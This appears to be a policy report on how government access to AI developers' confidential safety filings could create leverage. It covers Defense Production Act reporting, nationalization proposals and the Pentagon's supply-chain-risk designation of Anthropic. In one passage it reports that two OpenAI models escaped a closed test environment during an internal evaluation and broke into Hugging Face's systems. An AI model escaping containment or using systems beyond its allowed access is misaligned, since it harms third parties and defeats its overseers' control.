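# Government leverage over AI companies from access to their confidential safety information

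## How confidential safety information could give a government bargaining power

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give governments a growing amount of safety information that the public does not see. These confidential filings include results of tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports, internal risk assessments and, in some cases, the models themselves before release. Laws require some of these filings, and companies have agreed to provide others.

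The usual argument for these filings is that officials cannot manage a risk they know nothing about, but a filing may also be useful to its holder in ways that have little to do with the risk. An official who knows of an embarrassing test failure, or of a launch planned for next month, may be able to get the company to agree to something it would otherwise refuse. This is leverage, the ability to obtain a concession because refusing would be worse for the company than agreeing. Informational leverage is the part that the government would lose if it did not have the confidential information. The rest comes from powers the government has anyway, such as contracts, export controls and fines. Rules about who may see a filing can reduce only the informational part.

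In 2026 the US government was seeking more of this information while using strong powers against a company that supplies it. The Pentagon moved to designate the developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, set up voluntary early government access to unreleased models. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration has not published the framework for this access. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it also declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*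 (2026) described the companies' position as a "need to keep the government happy."

### What developers hand over

Capability results record what a model can do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report evidence of deception, skill in finding and exploiting software flaws, biological capabilities and long-term planning. Because developers often run these tests before release, the results show an official how dangerous a coming product may be and how advanced it is. Some companies have promised to share the most serious findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded a commitment by Anthropic to notify a US government entity if a model needs stronger protections than "ASL-2," a tier on the company's own scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind used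 softer wording, saying that it "aims to share information" with authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk that the company has not mitigated. An official could learn from even a brief notice of this kind that the company itself considers the model dangerous.

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, escaped a closed test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that US state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report this, and that a report under those laws would need little more than a date and a short summary. They wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar incidents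 had happened before. Those details would help regulators learn from the event, and would also show whether the company had been careless. Chinese rules already go further in one respect. The Future of Life Institute noted that they require a provider of generative AI that detects illegal content or misuse to stop it, correct the problem and promptly inform the authorities.

Internal risk assessments contain the company's own judgment of its models, including those that only its staff use. Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to be more capable than public ones in most cases, and note that developers may run them with fewer safeguards. Kolt and colleagues' list also covers organizational failings, such as review procedures that did not work or that the company never adopted. Such documents show what managers knew and when, which in many legal settings separates an accident from negligence.

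Unlike the other filings, pre-release access gives officials the model itself, so they can run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024. The trade publication The Next Web reported that these took place under agreements with only two companies until Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a further step added by the June order. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." If it is, the developer is expected under the order to give the government access 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners," organizations that may use it before general release. This access gives officials a good idea of the launch timetable. It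 may also let them find something the developer missed and so could not have reported.

### Five routes from information to leverage

The simplest use of a confidential filing is as evidence for a sanction. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a pattern called "governance by shakedown," in which officials find a nominal reason to use a discretionary power, impose or threaten harm with it, and then offer relief in exchange for concessions. A filing can supply the reason. It helps the government most when a court will examine the penalty closely, because the government then needs real proof and the company will find its own test results hard to dispute. Where a thin pretext is enough, the government could have acted without the filing.

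Confidential information can also show a government when a company is most vulnerable to pressure. A month's delay hurts a developer far more just before a major launch than in a quiet period, and a company still repairing a security flaw has strong reasons to avoid a public dispute. The closest theory comes from international relations. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit global networks such as SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments. It distinguishes a "panopticon effect," in which a state gains an advantage by observing what passes through a network's hubs, from a "chokepoint effect," in which it limits or penalizes others' use of those hubs. The observing state can, among other things, negotiate better, and some states can exploit one effect without the other. The paper is about rival states, so applying it to a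 regulator and its own companies is an analogy. In a recent case that fits the analogy, OpenAI told US officials about its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before a launch on June 26, 2026, and at their request it began with a small group of partners. Advance notice did not force OpenAI to agree, but without it the officials could have objected only after the launch.

A strategic leak is the release or threatened release of confidential information in order to influence the company it concerns. The threat would be most useful to an agency with few formal powers. CAISI could be such an agency, since it cannot compel disclosure and, in The Next Web's assessment, relies on reputational and political pressure. But a leak may break the law, and companies that share information voluntarily can stop doing so. The threat is therefore most believable from an official who does not expect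 to need the next filing, or whose part in the leak nobody could prove.

An agency that holds comparable filings from several competitors can compare them, while none of the companies can see the others' filings. Officials could tell one developer that its safeguards are the weakest in the industry, and the developer would have no way to check. Reporting schemes can build in this asymmetry for good reasons. Kolt and colleagues proposed removing companies' names from certain damaging reports before other developers see them, while letting government bodies with reliable security see the names. This would protect companies' reputations, but it would also make the government the only party that knows who reported what. CAISI's newer agreements increase the number of companies it can compare from two to five.

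The last way a government could gain bargaining power is through forbearance, a decision not to use a power it could lawfully use. Deacon's *Administrative Forbearance* analyzes something narrower, the authority that Congress sometimes gives an agency to deprive parts of a statute of legal force. An agency can offer to overlook only the violations it knows about, so each one it learns of in confidence gives it something more to trade. If the public never learns of a violation, outsiders can't tell that the agency overlooked it. Nor can they detect selective enforcement, in which an agency applies a rule to some violators and spares others for reasons unrelated to the violation. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, raises a similar concern about officials who threaten new regulation to change a company's behavior. That practice is largely invisible to outsiders, and Álvarez Ugarte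 recommends more transparency in routine contacts between regulators and companies.

In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended agencies' use of threats in place of formal law when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, but found it much harder to justify in settled industries. Frontier AI fits the first description well. However, Wu's defense concerns the choice between threats and rules, and does not justify every demand an agency might make. An agency could use the same filing to pressure a company into adopting better safeguards or granting political favors.

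### A simple formula

The five routes can be put into one expression:

leverage = (chance of sanction if the company refuses − chance if it agrees) × loss from the sanction + expected loss from a threatened leak

The subtraction is there because a company gains nothing by agreeing if the sanction is equally likely whether it agrees or refuses. The leak term likewise counts only the risk that refusing adds. The result is the most money that a company concerned only with its finances would give up to comply.

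In an invented example, a developer faces a possible sanction that would cost it $2 billion. Without a confidential filing, the chance of the sanction is 30% if the developer refuses a government demand and 10% if it agrees. A filing with damaging test results raises the chance after a refusal to 50%. Refusing would then also carry a 40% risk of a leak that would cost the developer $0.5 billion.

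| | No filing | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sanction if the company refuses | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of sanction if it agrees | 10% | 10% |
| Difference × $2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Expected loss from a threatened leak | none | $0.2 billion |
| Leverage | $0.4 billion | $1.0 billion |

Informational leverage is the difference between the two totals, $0.6 billion. The developer would accept a demand costing it $0.3 billion even if the government didn't have the filing, but it would accept one costing $0.7 billion only because the government has it.

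The routes affect different parts of the expression. Evidence raises the chance of a sanction after refusal, and a comparison with rivals can do the same by singling a company out. Good timing raises the loss. A believable promise of forbearance lowers the chance of a sanction after agreement. If the promise is unreliable, the company has less reason to agree because officials might punish it anyway. A filing can also reduce leverage. If the test results in the example had been reassuring and had cut the chance of a sanction after refusal from 30% to 15%, leverage would have fallen to $0.1 billion, leaving aside any leak. A company confident in its safety record may therefore want to give the government more information.

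Legislators can try to block particular ways of gaining leverage from the information. A use-limitation clause forbids using information for any purpose other than the one the government collected it for, which makes it less useful as evidence. A firewall clause keeps it from particular officials or agencies, such as enforcement staff. Data minimization means collecting and keeping only what the stated purpose needs, so that there is less to leak or compare. Farrell and Newman describe a parallel in data protection, where EU privacy laws limit what commercial internet providers may collect or store, making it harder for European governments to exploit the panopticon effect.

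### The developer's head start

Most writing on AI reporting starts from the concern that the state knows too little. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Kolt and colleagues describe an inherent information deficit between industry and government, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists correcting that imbalance as one purpose of Europe's reporting rules. Government also lacks staff and money. Axios reported that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates it needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan. Less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. The developer usually chooses which tests to run and writes the report. On this view,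 a filing only narrows the state's disadvantage, and the problem is the government's weakness rather than its leverage.

Confidential safety information can give a government bargaining power even though the company knows more overall. An official does not need to understand how a model works to use a report that the company took weeks to notice a break-in. The government gains power when it can use such a fact in a way the company would make concessions to prevent. For that, it matters more that courts, customers and rivals have not seen the filing than that the company has greater expertise. An agency that cannot interpret test results will struggle to use them as evidence or to rank companies by them, but it needs no technical skill to know a launch date or pass a document to a reporter.

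Whether information gave a government leverage in a particular dispute is therefore a factual matter, and four questions help to settle it.

1. What did the government know that the public did not? If the decisive facts were already public, a confidential filing cannot explain the result.
2. What power was it joined to? A leak can do harm by itself, but most information needs a fine, a contract, an export control or some other sanction behind it.
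3. What did the government demand? A request to fix the danger described in the filing is ordinary regulation, while an unrelated demand suggests that officials used the filing as a bargaining chip.
4. Would the outcome have differed without the information? If the government could have made the same threat just as credibly without the filing, the leverage came from the power alone.

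## Reporting under the Defense Production Act and proposals to nationalize AI developers

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, led to the first compulsory federal filings on AI safety. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry in the interest of national defense. The law also allows the government to tell companies whose orders to fill first, so critics worried about what reporting would lead to. By 2025, a Senate bill combined compulsory disclosure with a study of nationalization.

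### The 2023 reporting duty

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models," broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. An interim rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

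The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, required developers to describe training under way or planned, who held the model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and how the company protected both. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for dangerous behavior and weaknesses. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to report results only for tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

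Commerce began on January 26, 2024 with a mandatory survey that would reach some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). In a September 2024 notice in the Federal Register, the department proposed quarterly reports. Each quarter, a developer would disclose any qualifying training run or cluster that it planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which could go beyond the topics in the order, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

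Such reports would have let officials see large training runs across companies months in advance. The Act prohibits the government from publishing the reports unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This exception gave the president a lawful way to release a report, so a threat to disclose one would not necessarily have been a threat to break the law.

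President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Act itself grants the power to demand information, so as long as it remains in force, a president could order similar reports without asking Congress.

A year after Biden signed the 2023 order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that developers had given it red-team results and their plans to train powerful models, as part of their filings under the order. No official is known to have used those filings to obtain a concession. This is only weak evidence that none did, since a company that gave in to a private threat would have little reason to announce it. But officials also had few opportunities, because the scheme ran for less than a year after the survey, and Commerce said in September 2024 that all or virtually all models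 then in use fell below the order's minimum threshold.

### Why critics saw reporting as a first step

The Act's best-known powers are priority orders and allocation. A priority order requires a company to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Allocation lets the president decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. In AI, the government might use these powers to give a military project priority at a data center or to reserve computing capacity for it. It is much less clear whether the government could use the Act to force a developer to retrain a model or remove its restrictions. This question became practical in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the ultimatum.

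The information power exists to support these other powers. It lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce argued that the government must be ready to act to ensure that US companies' models are available to the defense industry, and that it needed the reports to judge whether action was necessary. A developer reading this would have had good reason to think that its answers might influence later orders.

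The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that the order relied on a Cold War law even though the order was partly motivated by concerns about algorithmic discrimination and job losses. Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime measure into a general tool for intervening in the economy by expanding the definition of national defense. But the Commerce Department has long used the same power to demand information when surveying industries about such things as employment, supply chains and finances, so a demand under the Act is not in itself a sign that the government plans to take control. The 2023 order differed from an ordinary survey mainly because it required companies to report continuously and to include future products.

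### Control by degrees

Under full nationalization, a government takes ownership and control of a company. In 2024, AI governance researchers argued that the United States was more likely to pursue "soft nationalization," in which the government gradually gains control over developers' decisions while private shareholders keep ownership.

They argue that the government will want more say over how private US companies develop and deploy AI, because those companies lead in a technology with large effects on national security and the government puts a high priority on military and technological superiority. Full government ownership would be expensive, would face strong legal and political resistance, and might slow the innovation that gave the country its lead. A combination of lesser measures could meet most security goals with fewer of these drawbacks, so officials would try those first and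 add to them as their concern grew.

These measures range from mild to severe. For training, the government could start with reports, then require approval for large runs, then license developers, and finally ban some kinds of development. For management, it could place advisers in a company, then take board seats, then approve or appoint executives, as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Several of these sequences begin with disclosure of training milestones, computing power, major customers or uses of a model. This supports the critics' view that reporting is a first step, but reporting does not make the later steps inevitable.

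One objection is that the argument treats AI too much like an ordinary industry. If officials believed that a company was about to build a system far more capable than people, they might find a way around the legal and financial obstacles and take over the company outright. Defenders of the soft version reply that this belief would probably take years to spread through government, and that officials would use lesser measures in the meantime. They also question what ownership would add once the government controlled the uses of AI it cared about.

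By mid-2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judged that soft nationalization was "already underway" in the United States but that formal nationalization was not close. It described a sequence in which the government first gains visibility into developers, then requires its permission for some training and releases, and then integrates developers into defense and intelligence work. In this account, outright takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

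The general prediction of stronger government control has held up better than the predicted sequence. The government dropped its compulsory reporting scheme in January 2025, yet in 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's models and obtained early access to other companies' models through a nominally voluntary order. Stronger control evidently did not require a general federal reporting duty. The Cairo Review expected further control to come less from legislation than from improvised responses to crises.

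In June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund." PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) noted similar interest on the left from Senator Bernie Sanders. A minority stake is far from nationalization, but the 2024 argument had listed shareholding among the ways the government could gain influence. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed these ideas, placing them in a long line of calls for political control over new information technologies.

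### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A bill in Congress would make developers disclose much more than the 2023 order did. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, developers would have to provide the materials the program needs, which could include a system's code, training data and weights. For weights, the 2023 order required developers to report only who held them and how they were protected.

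Under the bill, a developer could not release a system, even as open-source software, unless it took part in the program and supplied what the department requested. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a system to pass any test before release. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog commentary, nevertheless called the disclosure duty and its penalty a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicted that it would certainly become active regulation.

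The bill instructs the program to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Its definition of superintelligence includes matching or exceeding human performance in most domains, working autonomously for long periods, and potentially modifying itself in ways that escape human control. The nationalization clause orders a study and gives the department no power to seize anything. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called it perhaps the bill's most controversial provision, and reported the sponsors' view that planning for extreme scenarios is a strength.

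The bill has no use-limitation or firewall clause. The testing would be classified, and general federal law restricts officials from publishing trade secrets, but nothing in the bill would stop the department from passing a developer's test results to the Pentagon or to prosecutors. Officials could also delay a release by requesting more material, because a developer that failed to supply it could not lawfully deploy. This pressure would come from the ban on deployment, so it would work even if the department learned nothing useful from the material.

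The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might help the bill get a hearing. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September, citing recent break-ins by AI agents and arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

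The closest successor is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that Sen. Blackburn's office published in March 2026. The section headings in its title on AI risk repeat those of S. 2938. The draft would require certain developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objected to the draft's instruction that the department study nationalization, among other things.

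Other members of Congress have taken different approaches. One discussion draft includes a role for independent verification organizations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. In September, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

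### Would filings lead to nationalization?

To decide whether to nationalize a developer, a government would need to know how dangerous or valuable its models were, and why lesser controls would not be enough. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the United States toward operational control or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold of dangerous capability.
- Regulators learn too late about a major training run or release, or cannot evaluate it.
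- The military comes to depend on a company's models.
- A rival country makes a breakthrough, or combines advanced AI with its military systems.

Confidential filings would be most relevant to the first trigger, though the company may make the important facts public anyway, as Anthropic did when it announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. The government would know about its own military's dependence without a filing, and would learn about foreign breakthroughs mainly from intelligence work or public sources. The second trigger is a lack of information, so good reporting could make a takeover less likely.

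Filings would be more useful for carrying out a takeover. The 2023 order required companies to report the location and capacity of computing clusters, who held the weights and how they secured them. Officials would need much of this to take physical control. S. 2938 could give the government a copy of the model. If the government had the weights, enough computing power and the legal right to use them, it could run that model without the company's cooperation. The developer would then have less to withhold in a negotiation, although it would still control the next model.

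Calls for public control have not depended on filings either. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) opens its case for a takeover with Anthropic's publicly reported position on how many deaths should lead regulators to block a model. Under S. 2938, by contrast, classified test results could help show whether superintelligence was likely, and so whether the department should develop nationalization options. An official could mention this to a reluctant developer, but Congress would have to act on the recommendation, so the threat would be much less immediate than a fine or a delayed release.

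### Legal and practical barriers

The president probably could not nationalize a developer without Congress. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act still gives the president considerable power to direct a company's work, but no general power to take over the company.

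If Congress authorized a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation, normally the market value of the property. The price could be enormous, and several leading AI labs belong to companies such as Google and Meta that build their other products around them. Trade secrets can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing or using secrets that a company had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. Because the claim depended on that promise, developers would have a weaker claim under a law that required them to hand over model weights without promising confidentiality.

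Compensation also makes nationalization less useful as a threat. If shareholders expected full value for their company, they would have no financial reason to make concessions to avoid a takeover. But if they expected the government to underpay them by $100 billion, a filing that raised the chance of nationalization from 1% to 2% only if the company refused to make concessions would create $1 billion of leverage. Even an unlikely takeover could therefore influence a company that doubted it would receive a fair price. Lesser controls usually require no compensation, which makes them cheaper to impose and easier to use as threats.

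The government could buy a developer's computers and weights, but it could not compel the researchers to stay. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state has far more power over private companies. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers or answered to a slow bureaucracy could fall behind despite privileged access to computing power. US officials would face the same problem, with competitors at home and abroad ready to hire anyone who left. The problem may shrink as AI takes over more of the research. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on how models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. A government that held a model capable of this would depend less on the people who had built it.

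## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to designate the company a "supply chain risk" under laws that officials had normally reserved for foreign adversaries. He made the designation within days. Anthropic's lawsuits then forced the government to show its evidence, which was mainly contract emails, public statements and press reports, and included no confidential safety filing.

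### From contract to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and fire on a target by itself.

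That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all of its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

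At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

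Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Michael finished a four-page justification after these posts, on March 2, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day.

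### Two designations

The Pentagon issued two designation letters, each under a different law (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*). Both laws require the secretary to find that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
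| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
| Court that reviewed it | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

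Besides cutting off direct sales, a designation lets the Pentagon bar a company as a subcontractor, so other military suppliers have to keep the company's products out of their work for the Pentagon. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the Pentagon had barred Anthropic as a subcontractor but still allowed contractors to use Claude in work for other customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the data company Palantir would have to stop using Claude in the Maven Smart System, a platform the military was using in its Iran campaign. It also reported that Microsoft had concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects.

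Hegseth's post had gone much further by forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, compared his order to the ban on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. That ban also covered contractors' non-federal operations, but Congress had explicitly authorized it. In court, the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider order.

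The order still did damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Contractors also began receiving requests to certify that they complied with supply chain rules. Lee and colleagues cite reports that the wording of these requests varied between contracting offices, so an answer correct for one contract might be wrong for another.

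### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review designations under § 4713. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on March 26. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she rejected the "Orwellian" idea that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

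On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer financial losses it could not recover, but they gave more weight to the harm of making the military keep an unwanted supplier of critical technology during a war.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and then made her injunction permanent. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, citing Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. She also found that the government had violated due process by imposing the ban without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The designation also did not meet the terms of § 3252, she ruled, because she read the statute as covering covert sabotage by an adversary and not an open contract dispute.

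She also found signs that national security was a pretext. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat," Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

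After a ruling against the Pentagon, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. This was legally correct as long as the § 4713 designation stood, because Lin had no power over it.

On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute about using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that § 4713 covers this kind of control whatever the supplier's motives. It found no retaliation because, in its view,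 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI regulation.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

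Anthropic replied that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not see how the military used it. Its two remaining restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing on military systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic would shape each one's behavior through training.

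The concern about future versions is reasonable, since tests may not reveal everything a developer has trained a model to do. But the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version and tests it first. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A general worry about opaque models is a better reason to test more or use several suppliers than to exclude one company. The government's case against Anthropic in particular depends on treating the company's open refusal as a sign of what it might do in secret, or on defining risk so broadly that it need not involve secrecy.

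Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the definition was too broad. She read § 4713 as aimed at people who subvert technology through deception, and said Anthropic had been honest and upfront about its restrictions.

The two courts reached opposite results and disagreed about the government's motive, but the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still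 open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What officials relied on

Lin found that Michael's memo contained the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote that the risk grew during the contract talks. It increased when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, when, by his account, the company demanded a role in approving operations, and when it made statements to the press. It increased for the last time when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not cite any capability test, incident report or internal risk assessment from the company.

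The rest of the evidence was similar:

| Material | Type of information | How the government used it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and meetings between Anthropic and the Pentagon | Private contract talks | To show that Anthropic wanted a veto over military decisions |
| Amodei's January essay, a newspaper interview and news reports | Public statements | To show that Anthropic had become hostile |
| An executive's question to a contractor about an operation | Private business conversation | To argue that Anthropic might interfere with operations |
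| Requests that Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | The government's experience as a customer | To argue in court that restrictions could block official work |
| A due diligence report dated February 26 | Outside vendor's research | To support the designation, though Lin found no evidence in it of the claimed risks |
| Amodei's internal memo criticizing the Pentagon | Leaked company document | To argue in court that trust had broken down |

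The leaked memo could not have influenced the original decision, because The Information published it on March 4, the day after Hegseth's determination.

An agency usually has to defend a decision using the record it compiled, so the Pentagon had a strong reason to include any damaging safety filing it held. The government put the entire record on the court's public docket and offered no evidence that a need for secrecy had stopped it from giving Anthropic notice. Officials may still have known more than they wrote down.

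The closest thing to confidential safety information was in Amodei's emails, which referred to Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes." The Pentagon had little use for this in the dispute, because arguing that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons would have meant agreeing with Anthropic.

The government's other information about Anthropic did not help its case either. Security officials had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the Pentagon tested each model before using it. Yet the record showed no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March 2. Michael's main claim in the memo, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, turned out to be wrong, and the government stopped relying on it. In this case, better technical information would have made the designation harder to justify.

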